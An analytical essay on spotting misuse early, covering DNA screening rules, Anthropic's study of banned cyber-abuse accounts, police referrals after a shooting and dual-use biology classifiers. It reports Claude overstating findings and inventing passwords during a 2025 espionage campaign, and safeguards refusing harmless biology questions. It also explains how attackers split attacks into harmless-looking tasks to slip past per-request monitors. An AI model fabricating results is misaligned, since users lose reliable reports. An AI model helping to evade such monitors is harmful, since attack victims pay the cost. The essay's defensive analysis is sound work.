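Horvitz (2026) reports in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* that a follow-up study tested four recently updated tools on shorter pieces of AI-redesigned sequences. Two of them reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, which exceeded the standard in the American guidelines, and upgrades improved the other two. Horvitz still considers new screening approaches urgent. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert said the harder problem is predicting dangerous proteins that do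 not exist yet. Suppliers cannot solve it by refusing every unfamiliar sequence, because that would block a wide range of legitimate research, as Baum and colleagues point out.

### Who has to screen

For most of its history, screening has been voluntary. In 2010 the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services recommended that suppliers check both customers and sequences. Several of the largest suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and wrote a Harmonized Screening Protocol with more practical detail than the government's guidance. Members compare orders with a shared database of regulated pathogens and supply genes from those pathogens only to laboratories doing legitimate research (Diggans and Leproust, 2019, *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*).

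The consortium's 80% is a share of the DNA, not of the companies. The remaining 20% could come from many small suppliers, and those that skip screening can charge less. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad and colleagues, 2026), from the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, therefore sets a goal that more than 80% of companies selling synthetic DNA or machines to make it will screen both orders and customers by 2030.

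Governments have moved towards requirements, but slowly:

| Place | Measure | Who it covers | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Framework of April 2024 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Replaced in November 2026 |
| United States | National policy of 5 November 2026 | Recipients of federal life-science funding | Issued; in full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Government screening guidance | Suppliers and users, as guidance | In place, without a legal duty to screen customers as of July 2026 |
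| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Suppliers across the EU | Published December 2025; still a draft in July 2026 |

The 2024 US framework required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screen orders (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days and to make screening "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" (Ballotpedia's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025)). The replacement came 15 months after that deadline.

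The main change under the new policy is that suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set standards for screening software and test it. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with NIST-verified software, check customers, report flagged orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. The government will publish a list of approved suppliers (CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*). A researcher who buys elsewhere can lose funding, and the violation can count against the whole institution (NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

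NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, identifies the policy's main gap as its failure to cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only these customers has little financial reason to screen. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's part depends on funding that Congress may not provide. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening beyond federal grantees, and NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law.

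Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, need a different rule because no supplier sees each order. The new policy requires the machine to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. The requirement applies only to new machines. Manufacturers may offer to exchange or buy back the many machines already in laboratories, but the policy does not oblige them to.

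Britain has so far preferred guidance on screening. An analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, estimated that every £1 spent on screening yields about £3.50 in security benefits. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) uses this estimate to argue for an American mandate. In February 2026 a minister told Parliament that the government had invited the centre to present its work (Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026)).

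RAND Europe compared three options for the EU and estimated average net benefits of €193 million a year for voluntary guidance, €1.1 billion for a condition attached to EU research funding, and €4.6 billion for a law covering the whole market. The law does so much better partly because screening deters and detects far more once almost every supplier does it. Each €1 of cost brings an estimated €6 of benefit, so the benefits would still exceed the costs if they were overstated by a factor of five, but not by a factor of ten. Errors of that size are possible because the confidence interval given earlier for the rate of fatal bioterrorist attacks spans a factor of more than 200. Sentinel Bio, which campaigns for screening, partly funded the study.

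American rules may also spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that foreign suppliers who want to sell to American laboratories may adopt the same standards.

### What AI companies can borrow

An AI company that runs its own models resembles a DNA supplier in some ways, because requests pass through its computers, software can flag some of them, and staff can ask who the customer is. Acelas and colleagues suggest that the same customer checks could control access to AI models with advanced biological abilities. A researcher might verify their employer and project once, then use functions that anonymous users can't.

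The content of a request to an AI model is much harder to check than a DNA order. A DNA supplier compares a sequence with a list that specialists can write, dispute and update, but there is no comparable list of dangerous conversations. The same question can come from a vaccine laboratory or an attacker, in any wording or language, and an answer that is harmless alone may help an attacker when combined with others. An AI company's classifier therefore has to estimate meaning and purpose, the two things that DNA suppliers find most expensive to judge.

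AI companies also have less time than DNA suppliers to review a suspicious request. A gene takes days to make, so a supplier can take an afternoon to check an order before shipping it, whereas a chatbot's user expects an answer in seconds. If the company reviews the conversation afterwards, it can close the account but cannot take back the answer. Reviewing before answering means that every false alarm interrupts a user's work. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot review those requests at all, just as a DNA supplier cannot review what someone makes on an unlocked benchtop synthesiser.

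In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Mandatory screening would put much of the cost on another industry, but a good argument for it is that a DNA supplier can check an order even if the buyer planned it with a model whose use no company can monitor.

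## What precedes AI-enabled cyberattacks

An intruder who uses AI needs a model, a way to pay for it and machines to attack from, and the companies that provide these may notice suspicious activity before the victim does. A computer intrusion requires no DNA or chemicals, so there is no materials supplier who could inspect an order.

Most of the public evidence comes from investigators at AI companies. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), Anthropic employees Guru, Moix and Klein studied 832 accounts that the company had banned from its Claude models for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

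### A year of banned accounts

Automated safeguards and human investigators had found the accounts. Anthropic banned more than 832 that year, and the researchers studied those that had left enough detail. They summarised what each account had done and matched the techniques in the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Like the intrusion kill chain, the catalogue divides an attack into stages, which it calls tactics, and lists the known techniques under each. The matching produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

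| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% (560 accounts) |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Interfering with security software | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% (54 accounts) |

The last row covers lateral movement, the security term for getting from the first computer an intruder controls to others on the same network. Ten times as many accounts were used to write malware, so attackers seem to use AI mostly to prepare and then do the break-in themselves.

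Account bans may partly explain why some attackers appear in the data only to prepare. If an account is closed while its user is still writing malware, its record won't include any later use of that malware to move through a network. Attackers can also do the later work with another company's model or without one. Accounts also don't correspond exactly to people, since one attacker may hold many accounts and several may share one.

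### Why the risk score adds its parts

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score combines how threatening the person behind the account seems, how much Claude added to the harm they asked for, and the impact, whether it has already happened or is only possible.

Security analysts traditionally calculate risk as threat × vulnerability × impact, so the risk is zero if any factor is zero. Multiplying makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack with a missing ingredient fails, but it works badly for early warning. A warning is most useful when someone has working malware and, as far as anyone knows, hasn't used it yet. A hypothetical account in this position might score 0.9 for its owner's malicious intent, 0.8 for the help Claude gave and 0 for impact, because nobody has found a victim. Multiplying these scores gives 0, while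 averaging them gives about 0.57.

Adding the scores also accounts for the opposite case, in which a novice who is only experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an attack that could spread by itself. This case scores 0 for intent and 0.85 for each of the other two parts, which also averages about 0.57.

These two people need very different treatment, and the total cannot tell them apart. It works as a place in a queue for investigators, who then have to look at the parts. Nor can it replace p in the rule for acting early, since that rule needs a probability. Guru and colleagues accept this, and describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, with no claim to predict whether an attack will succeed. (They could also have kept the multiplication and entered an estimate for harm that nobody has seen yet. The product collapses only when an analyst writes zero and means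 "unknown".)

Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts scoring medium or higher rose from about 33% to 56%. Attackers may well have become more dangerous, but the share could also have risen because fewer low-risk accounts left enough detail to include. For example, if the first half had 100 low-risk accounts and 50 riskier ones, the riskier share would be 33%. If the same 150 people returned in the second half, and all 50 riskier accounts but only 39 of the low-risk ones left enough detail, the riskier share would be 50 out of 89, or 56%, even though the attackers hadn't changed.

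Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed, but they also point to a change in what people asked for. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the use of AI to find valid accounts inside a compromised system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing, or sending deceptive messages to get access, fell by 8.6%. These changes are better evidence of a real shift than the scores, though they could also result from a change in which accounts Anthropic investigates most closely.

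### What went with a high score

Technical skill, which threat analysts have long relied on, was a weak sign. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so the two shared about 8% of their variation. The number of techniques an account used had a similar correlation, 0.27. The least skilled people in the data used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so a long list of techniques no longer suggests an expert. The roughly 80% of accounts that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had scores statistically indistinguishable from those of accounts that used only the chat window.

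Guru and colleagues found that hands-on work inside a victim's network was the best sign of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others in a network, had a mean risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. Several related activities, such as extracting stored passwords, were three to five times as common among the riskiest accounts as among the whole group.

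Lateral movement is the best sign available, but a gap of ten points on a 100-point scale is modest, and only 54 of the accounts used it. Between about 280 and 470 accounts scored medium or higher, depending on how many fell in each half of the year. Even if all 54 were among them, a monitor looking only for lateral movement would have found at most 19% of them.

The analysis is also somewhat circular. The researchers rightly removed skill from the score before testing how well skill predicted the rest. But they say lateral movement is among the most heavily weighted activities in the score, so part of the ten-point gap may come from how they built it. The score also includes impact, so an account scores higher for harm it has already done. To learn whether lateral movement gives early warning, somebody would have to score accounts before their first victim and then see which ones went on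 to attack.

Somebody moving through a victim's network has already broken in. If H is the intrusion, detecting that movement is outcome detection. The movement is a precursor only of later harms, such as the theft of a customer database.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 received the study's highest score, 100. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

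The group stood out because it used a system that linked the steps of an attack. Its operators chose a target, and the system divided the attack into small tasks, gave them to copies of Claude and used each result to decide on the next task. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stepped in at a few points, mainly to approve the move from scouting to attack and to decide what to steal. The group used 30 techniques, more than the median of 16, but this was not unusual, since dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar profiles and several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

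ATT&CK lists separate techniques and has no entry for linking steps in this way, so it could not record the most important sign. A monitor that reads one request at a time would also miss it, because each task looked legitimate in isolation. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually revealed the group. At its peak, the system also sent several requests a second, faster than any human could type.

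Request speed is of limited use as a warning sign because lawful coding agents also send requests faster than a person can type, and far more people run them now than in 2025. A long chain of linked security tasks is a more specific sign, but the evidence that it identifies the most dangerous actors comes largely from this one group, whose methods investigators studied after they knew what it had done. Hank Asher's list of suspects after the September 11 attacks had the same weakness.

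Whether Anthropic caught the campaign early depends on H. Detection came too late for the organisations that had already lost data. It may have come in time for the rest of the 30, but some of those attacks had probably failed already. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The number of intrusions the bans prevented is unknown.

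### No lawful users to compare with

Anthropic had already judged the users of all 832 accounts to be malicious. Like the clues from foiled plots, the data therefore show roughly how often a warning sign appears in malicious cases, P(X | H), but not its precision, which is the share of all users showing the sign who are malicious.

For cyberattacks this gap matters a great deal, because a whole profession does the same things legally. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks and report the weak points, and malware analysts write and take apart malicious code all day. Suppose a service has 800 attackers and 20,000 lawful security professionals among its users. If 6.5% of the attackers ask for help with lateral movement, that makes 52 people. Precision then depends on a number that the study does not supply:

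| Share of professionals who ask for the same help | Professionals flagged | Attackers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | 52 | 72% |
| 1% | 200 | 52 | 21% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 52 | 5% |

Looking for unusual techniques would not get around this, because attackers rarely use them. According to TechTarget, Verizon, the telecoms company, worked with Anthropic to analyse attackers' use of AI and found that fewer than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. Network defenders already have remedies for common techniques, but anyone monitoring an AI service will struggle to tell attackers from testers, who use the same ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reported that attackers, like other users, most often used AI for research and troubleshooting.

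Anthropic sends riskier dual-use requests through a verification programme, similar to the customer check in DNA screening, so that approved defenders can keep working. This should remove many false positives, but professional standing does not guarantee good intentions. One extortionist in Anthropic's later cases claimed to have collected $2,000 and $5,000 from two of his victims through bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws.

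So the study describes the attackers Anthropic caught well, and it may help investigators decide which suspects to look at first. It gives no reason to think any of the signs would pick out an attacker among millions of ordinary users, and it cannot describe the attackers Anthropic missed.

### Keys, accounts and servers

Attackers also leave signs in how they obtain and run their tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five intrusion campaigns at length. In all five, the intruders had stolen data before Anthropic blocked them. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, which are less likely to include operations that ended before their first victim, so these five don't prove that monitoring usually comes too late.

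Some attackers use stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use somebody's paid AI account. In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, targeting 42 organisations connected with European politics and breaking into at least 14. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a key during one intrusion and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

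A thief with a stolen access key gets free computing, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner, so the AI company has no suspicious new account to notice. The theft harms the owner and is a precursor of harm to whomever the thief attacks next. In both cases, Anthropic pieced the campaign together when there were already victims.

**Resold access.** Brokers often pass stolen keys to resellers, who offer AI access at a discount. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports Google's finding that average underground prices for such accounts more than doubled during the year, which Google attributes to rising demand. Prices would also rise if fewer stolen accounts survived long enough to be sold, so price alone is a poor guide to the number of attackers.

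Buying from a reseller is also weak evidence of a buyer's intent, since the buyer may only want a lower price. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold what it called cheap Claude access, but it sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. The customers in this case were victims, and Anthropic's report covers the period after the thefts began.

**Accounts created in bulk.** An attacker who plans to use many accounts has to register them first, so bulk registration comes closer than the other signs to giving warning before an attack. In its May report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one China-linked group that tried to use a program that automatically registers premium AI accounts, and another that pooled accounts from several AI companies. Google does not link either observation to the date of a particular attack, so the lead time is unknown.

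Fake accounts are also used for purposes other than cyberattacks. Two of the largest pools in Anthropic's September report had nearly 5,000 and 5,380 accounts, and the Chinese AI companies Alibaba and Moonshot used them to copy Claude's abilities or to have Claude answer their own customers. Bulk registration is therefore a strong sign of fraud but a much weaker sign of a coming intrusion. The difference hardly matters if the company only closes the accounts, since honest customers rarely need large numbers of false identities, but it would matter if the company reported every such pool to the police as a planned cyberattack.

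**Domains and hosting.** Attackers need web addresses and rented servers, and some now use AI to get them. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation in which automated workflows researched and registered domain names, then set up the servers that sent phishing emails. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In principle, Anthropic could see this work before the first email went out, but its published account comes from an investigation that also found stolen mailboxes.

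A suspicious domain name can be misleading about the domain's purpose. One of the ShinyHunters affiliates registered a domain that imitated the French national police. Anthropic believes it was branding for a shop selling stolen payment cards, rather than a trap for the public as the name might suggest.

Investigators have found some of their best evidence on attackers' servers, usually because the attackers were careless. The most striking case is in Google's November 2026 report, summarised in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). Google's analysts examined a server where the hackers kept their tools and found a system of AI agents that studied newly published software fixes, worked out what flaw each one repaired, and wrote and launched attacks on machines that had not yet installed the fix. No human took part at any stage. *Google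 finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the server was exposed to the internet. The server also held data from victims, apparently including French media, entertainment and education websites. The discovery therefore came after harm had occurred, although it may have helped protect later targets.

**Ready-made agent frameworks.** The espionage group of 2025 had to build its own system for linking the steps of an attack, but anyone can now download one. Developers publish these frameworks for penetration testers, and several of the campaigns in Anthropic's September report used them or adapted versions. Having one is a poor sign of bad intent, because many lawful users do similar work.

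Attackers can also use these frameworks against organisations that have not asked for a test. According to Google, the frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to catch. The organisation under attack sees this traffic, but only once the attack has begun. Public warnings come even later. Markovic reports that the FBI issued an alert about one such framework, ARTEX, on 13 November 2026, and that attackers had been using it since at least August.

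Google caught one China-linked espionage group while it was still trying to build an attack tool. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the group asked Gemini, Google's model, to help design an automated framework for the early steps of an intrusion. Google could see this work because the model ran on its own servers, and it disabled the accounts and other assets involved. Another China-linked group appears to have run open-weight models on cloud computers it had broken into, where no AI company could monitor what it typed.

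### How much warning a fast attack allows

Single steps of an attack now take hours, while the campaigns they belong to can last for weeks:

| Case | What the attackers did | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Found and exploited a weakness in one target | 1–4 hours |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | Extracted and sorted one database | 2–6 hours |
| ShinyHunters affiliates | Went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems | About 3 hours |
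| Cloud break-in that Google reported in September 2026 | Stole thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours |
| Russian-speaking extortionist | Attacked about 30 AI companies | About 4 days |
| French-speaking activist | Attacked political organisations using stolen keys | A month |

Three hours is probably too short for a person to check an alert and get the victim to act on it. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the espionage campaign after detecting it, although it banned accounts as it found them. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, expects criminals to prefer "attacks that are faster than we can respond to", according to ITPro.

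Anthropic now automatically blocks some requests on its most capable models, including those for ransomware or for stealing data in bulk. Software can respond within seconds, so a few minutes of lead time are enough. A false positive interrupts a lawful tester's work, but this does far less harm than a police visit. A company can therefore reasonably block a request on weaker evidence than it would need to refer the user to the police.

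When a campaign has many victims, finding the first one quickly may prevent most of the harm. Suppose an attacker breaks into a new organisation every six hours for ten days, which makes 40 victims. If the AI company notices the first intrusion and closes the account after two days, the attacker reaches eight organisations and the other 32 are spared. Stopping the attacker before the first intrusion would spare only eight more, so in this example watching for precursors adds less than one might expect.

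The calculation assumes that closing the account stops the attacker. But an attacker with more stolen keys may return within the hour, and one who runs a model on their own machine has no account to close. The calculation also gives every victim equal weight. When ShinyHunters affiliates broke into one software provider, they took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, so an alarm after the break-in would have come too late for all of them.

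Defenders can gain time by looking for signs of preparation, which may begin long before the break-in. Anthropic's September report describes a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who ran AI agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws in security products. One of the group's workflows found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. An AI company could detect work like this weeks before anyone used the results, but it would also flag lawful researchers who look for flaws to get them fixed.

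Some preparation takes place in public. When a software maker releases a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, so the fix is a precursor of attacks on anyone who has not installed it. AI has made the attack code that appears online afterwards less reliable as a sign, though it seems more specific than the fix. Fixes for two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites, came out on 21 October 2026, and hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. A security team that tested every one would have spent much of its time on misleading signs, which Wohlstetter called noise.

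A website owner can install the fix without judging anyone's intentions or putting anyone under suspicion. If no attack was coming, the owner has only done maintenance that was due anyway. In the rule for acting early, C is therefore so small that even a low probability of attack justifies the work.

This approach cannot help with zero-days, flaws that attackers know about before the software's maker does. Otto reports that Google counted 22 that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. In its May 2026 report, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes criminals who planned to use a zero-day in a popular tool for managing computer systems to attack many targets at once. Google found the attack program first and told the tool's maker, and it says its discovery "may have prevented its use". Its analysts are confident that the criminals used an AI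 model to find the flaw and write the program, but do not believe the model was Gemini. Google therefore detected the threat by finding the finished program, without seeing the conversations that produced it.

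## Deciding when to act on an ambiguous sign

A conversation about guns or a question about how a virus spreads has many innocent explanations, while a finished attack program has few. An AI company has to decide how to respond to these ambiguous signs without knowing the user's intent. OpenAI faced that decision in June 2025, when it closed the account of a user who later killed eight people. Anthropic faced it in 2026, when it closed accounts used by working biologists without knowing whether any of them meant harm.

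### The threshold OpenAI applied in June 2025

Van Dort writes in *Closing the Reporting Gap* that a user had described scenarios involving gun violence to ChatGPT, and that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the posts after software flagged them. Owen and Hayes (2026) write in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that employees debated whether to tell the Canadian police, and the company's leadership decided against it. OpenAI closed the account for breaking its rules but did not report the user to the police.

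On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself (Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). OpenAI did not discover that she had used a second ChatGPT account until after her name became public. Its existing system for recognising banned users who return had missed her.

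The test in June 2025 was whether the account showed "credible and imminent planning". Credibility is about how likely the harm is, and imminence is about how soon it would happen. An attack eight months away is not imminent, so a reviewer could have applied the test correctly and still made no referral. A rule like this excludes the earliest warnings, which give police the most time to respond calmly.

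OpenAI had a legal reason to consider how urgent a danger was. Van Dort explains that American law generally forbids providers from giving customers' data to the government, except in an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury that "requires disclosure without delay". Canadian privacy law also permitted disclosure in an emergency, but neither country's law required it.

After the shooting, Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting, and O'Leary described the company's looser criteria in her letter of 26 February 2026. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack for OpenAI to refer a case, and mental health and behavioural experts help to assess difficult cases. The company still looks for an "imminent and credible risk", but O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

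OpenAI could easily make that promise once everyone knew what the user had done. The promise would mean more if OpenAI also reported how many other accounts the new criteria flag, and how many of those belong to people who never hurt anyone.

A looser threshold also doesn't affect accounts that are already closed unless someone reviews them again. OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months" before the letter, and therefore before the attack. Diab reports in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that the company agreed in March 2026 to review past cases under its new protocols.

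### What the police already knew

Diab, a law professor, points out that the police knew far more about the attacker than OpenAI did. Officers had gone to her home several times on mental health calls, and she had been hospitalized involuntarily more than once. Police had also seized firearms from the home, and the guns' lawful owner then petitioned to have them returned. Diab concludes that AI companies lack the context to judge a threat.

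The same facts can support a referral, because the police could have added the context that OpenAI lacked. Bayes' rule has a convenient form for this:

odds after the sign = odds before the sign × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a dangerous person is to produce the sign than a harmless one. Suppose it is 100 for a particular conversation. If the company knows nothing else about the user and starts from odds of one in a million, the conversation raises the chance of an attack to about one in 10,000. If the police start from one in 1,000 because they know about the person's history and the guns in the house, the same conversation raises it to about one in 11.

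The real figure would probably be lower, since people in a mental health crisis may talk about violence more often without acting on it. The two signs would then overlap, like two classifiers that read the same message. Police would also have to look up everyone a company referred, and would find nothing on most of them. In this case the officers already had several reasons to worry, so we can't know whether one more would have changed what they did.

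### Referrals and law since the shooting

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred users to law enforcement more than 200 times (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). The company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the effect of the new criteria is unknown. It also did not say how many referrals led to arrests. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, according to O'Leary's letter. Even 1,000 referrals a year would concern at most one user in 200,000, which suggests that OpenAI is not yet referring every angry conversation to the police.

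The Korean news report *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) describes a Florida case in which a 25-year-old financial analyst repeatedly told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend. He recorded places she visited and described waiting for her in a car park. OpenAI told the FBI, which told local investigators. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, with electronic monitoring for two of them. He had also told ChatGPT that he had bought guns, but his lawyer denied that he had bought any, so even a detailed plan can contain claims that only an investigator can check.

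In a less clear case, described by Rijo, a Brazilian farmer allegedly discussed with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI's information reached Brazil through the FBI, and the authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic tag. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. A user's messages can be misleading without the replies, for example if the chatbot had proposed a story and the user was continuing it.

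OpenAI cites the Brazilian case as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plots, but a few cases that the company chose cannot show what share of its more than 200 referrals involved real threats. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing outcomes or error rates.

Anthropic also refers users to police. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports within six weeks, one about a user who allegedly threatened the company's chief executive. Brinsa found no published threshold for either report.

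Canada has so far responded with Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026. The bill would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general wanted the bill to do more. In October, the justice minister tabled a statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

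Access to the evidence needed to judge OpenAI's decision remains in dispute. British Columbia sued the company in California in September, and the province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The company is also contesting an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026). Until outsiders can read the conversations, they cannot tell whether the reviewers missed something obvious or made a reasonable judgement that turned out badly.

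### Five cases of biological research

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the user talked about violence, and it was unclear whether she meant it. In the five biological cases that Anthropic published in September 2026, the users were scientists who never mentioned an attack, but their work could lead to either a medicine or a weapon.

| Type of research | What raised concern besides the topic | What Anthropic's biological classifier did |
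|---|---|---|
| Making a virus more harmful | Plans to do the work at a military institute; concealed access | Blocked the requests that started the investigation |
| Adapting a bird virus to mammals | Concealed location and identity | Kept the work on the company's weakest models |
| How a family of viruses evades the immune system | Concealed access; a state-associated laboratory | Allowed it |
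| Designing molecules based on venoms | Concealed location; a state-supported programme | Largely allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins | Deliberately vague progress reports; a national programme | Largely allowed it |

The classifier let most of the last two projects through by design. Anthropic built it to stop novices from obtaining known weapons with potentially catastrophic effects, and the people in these projects were experts working on new compounds.

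Anthropic could not establish what any of the scientists intended, and says it is not claiming they meant harm. It therefore gave much weight to affiliation and concealment. After its software blocked a grant application for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, staff investigated further partly because the work was planned at a military institute. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that he did not know whether anyone meant to weaponise the research, "but a military institution doing gain-of-function research is concerning."

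Concealment is a weaker sign of dangerous use than it looks, because Anthropic does not offer its models in certain countries, and a scientist there has to hide their location to use Claude for anything, including a cancer study. In the venom and toxin cases, the stated reason for the bans was that the users had broken these regional rules. Anthropic could enforce the rules without deciding whether the research was dangerous, so the bans are poor evidence that it can recognise a weapons programme.

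Over 30 days, Anthropic looked at activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. If "most" means at least 18, flagging research by affiliation alone would be right at most about half the time, even if the aim were only to find dual-use research. The precision for weapons work is unknown because Anthropic has not confirmed any.

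Interviewing the scientists might not settle the matter either. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme with thousands of researchers. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they could have answered every question about their intentions honestly.

### How common dual-use biology is

*The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often harmless biologists do such work. The researchers started with 52,713 papers that biologists had posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a public website for research that journals have not yet reviewed. They searched these for the names of controlled organisms, techniques and policy terms, and kept 2,361. They then used the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent to have a language model, GPT-4.1, score each paper from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria, such as whether the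 work could widen the range of hosts that a virus infects. They ran the scoring three times and flagged any paper that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. If the other 1,361 papers found by the keyword search resemble these 1,000, and the search missed nothing, the model would flag about 550 of the 52,713 papers, or 1%. These papers were published openly under their authors' own names.

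The 1% is a rough figure. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the same kind of papers an average score of 0.19, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1, so the share flagged depends heavily on which model is used. When the researchers compared three runs of GPT-4.1, its scores fell short of the usual standard of reliability on every criterion, and they had no large group of experts to check them. But the researchers also tested 500 papers that the keyword search had rejected, and these scored close to zero. The models can evidently recognise the subject, even if they give different scores for how worrying it is.

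Suppose 100,000 biologists use an AI service and 1% of them do work that looks dual-use. A classifier that detects this subject matter perfectly will flag 1,000 people. If one of them is building a weapon, the classifier's precision for finding weapon builders is 0.1%. Better detection of the subject matter can't raise that figure, because the other 999 people really are doing dual-use research.

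Published error rates would make it easier to judge how far actual classifiers fall short of this. Anthropic's September report gives no false-positive rate for its biological classifier. Its nearest figure comes from an Iranian hacking operation, in which Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. That gives some indication of sensitivity to obvious requests in one operation, but not of how many harmless requests the model refuses. SecureDNA's developers, by contrast, published the share of ordinary DNA orders that their system would wrongly withhold.

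User complaints don't establish how often safeguards refuse harmless questions. In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist writes that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 at its release blocked questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The post gives no count of refusals, so this experience could be common or rare. Even a low rate can affect many people. If a service receives 10 million harmless biology questions a day and wrongly refuses 0.1%, that is 10,000 wrongful refusals a day.

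### Checking the user instead of the question

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities is through trusted-access programmes, which check users the way DNA screening checks customers. It would still block the most dangerous requests for everyone, and would keep enough data to notice misuse by approved users.

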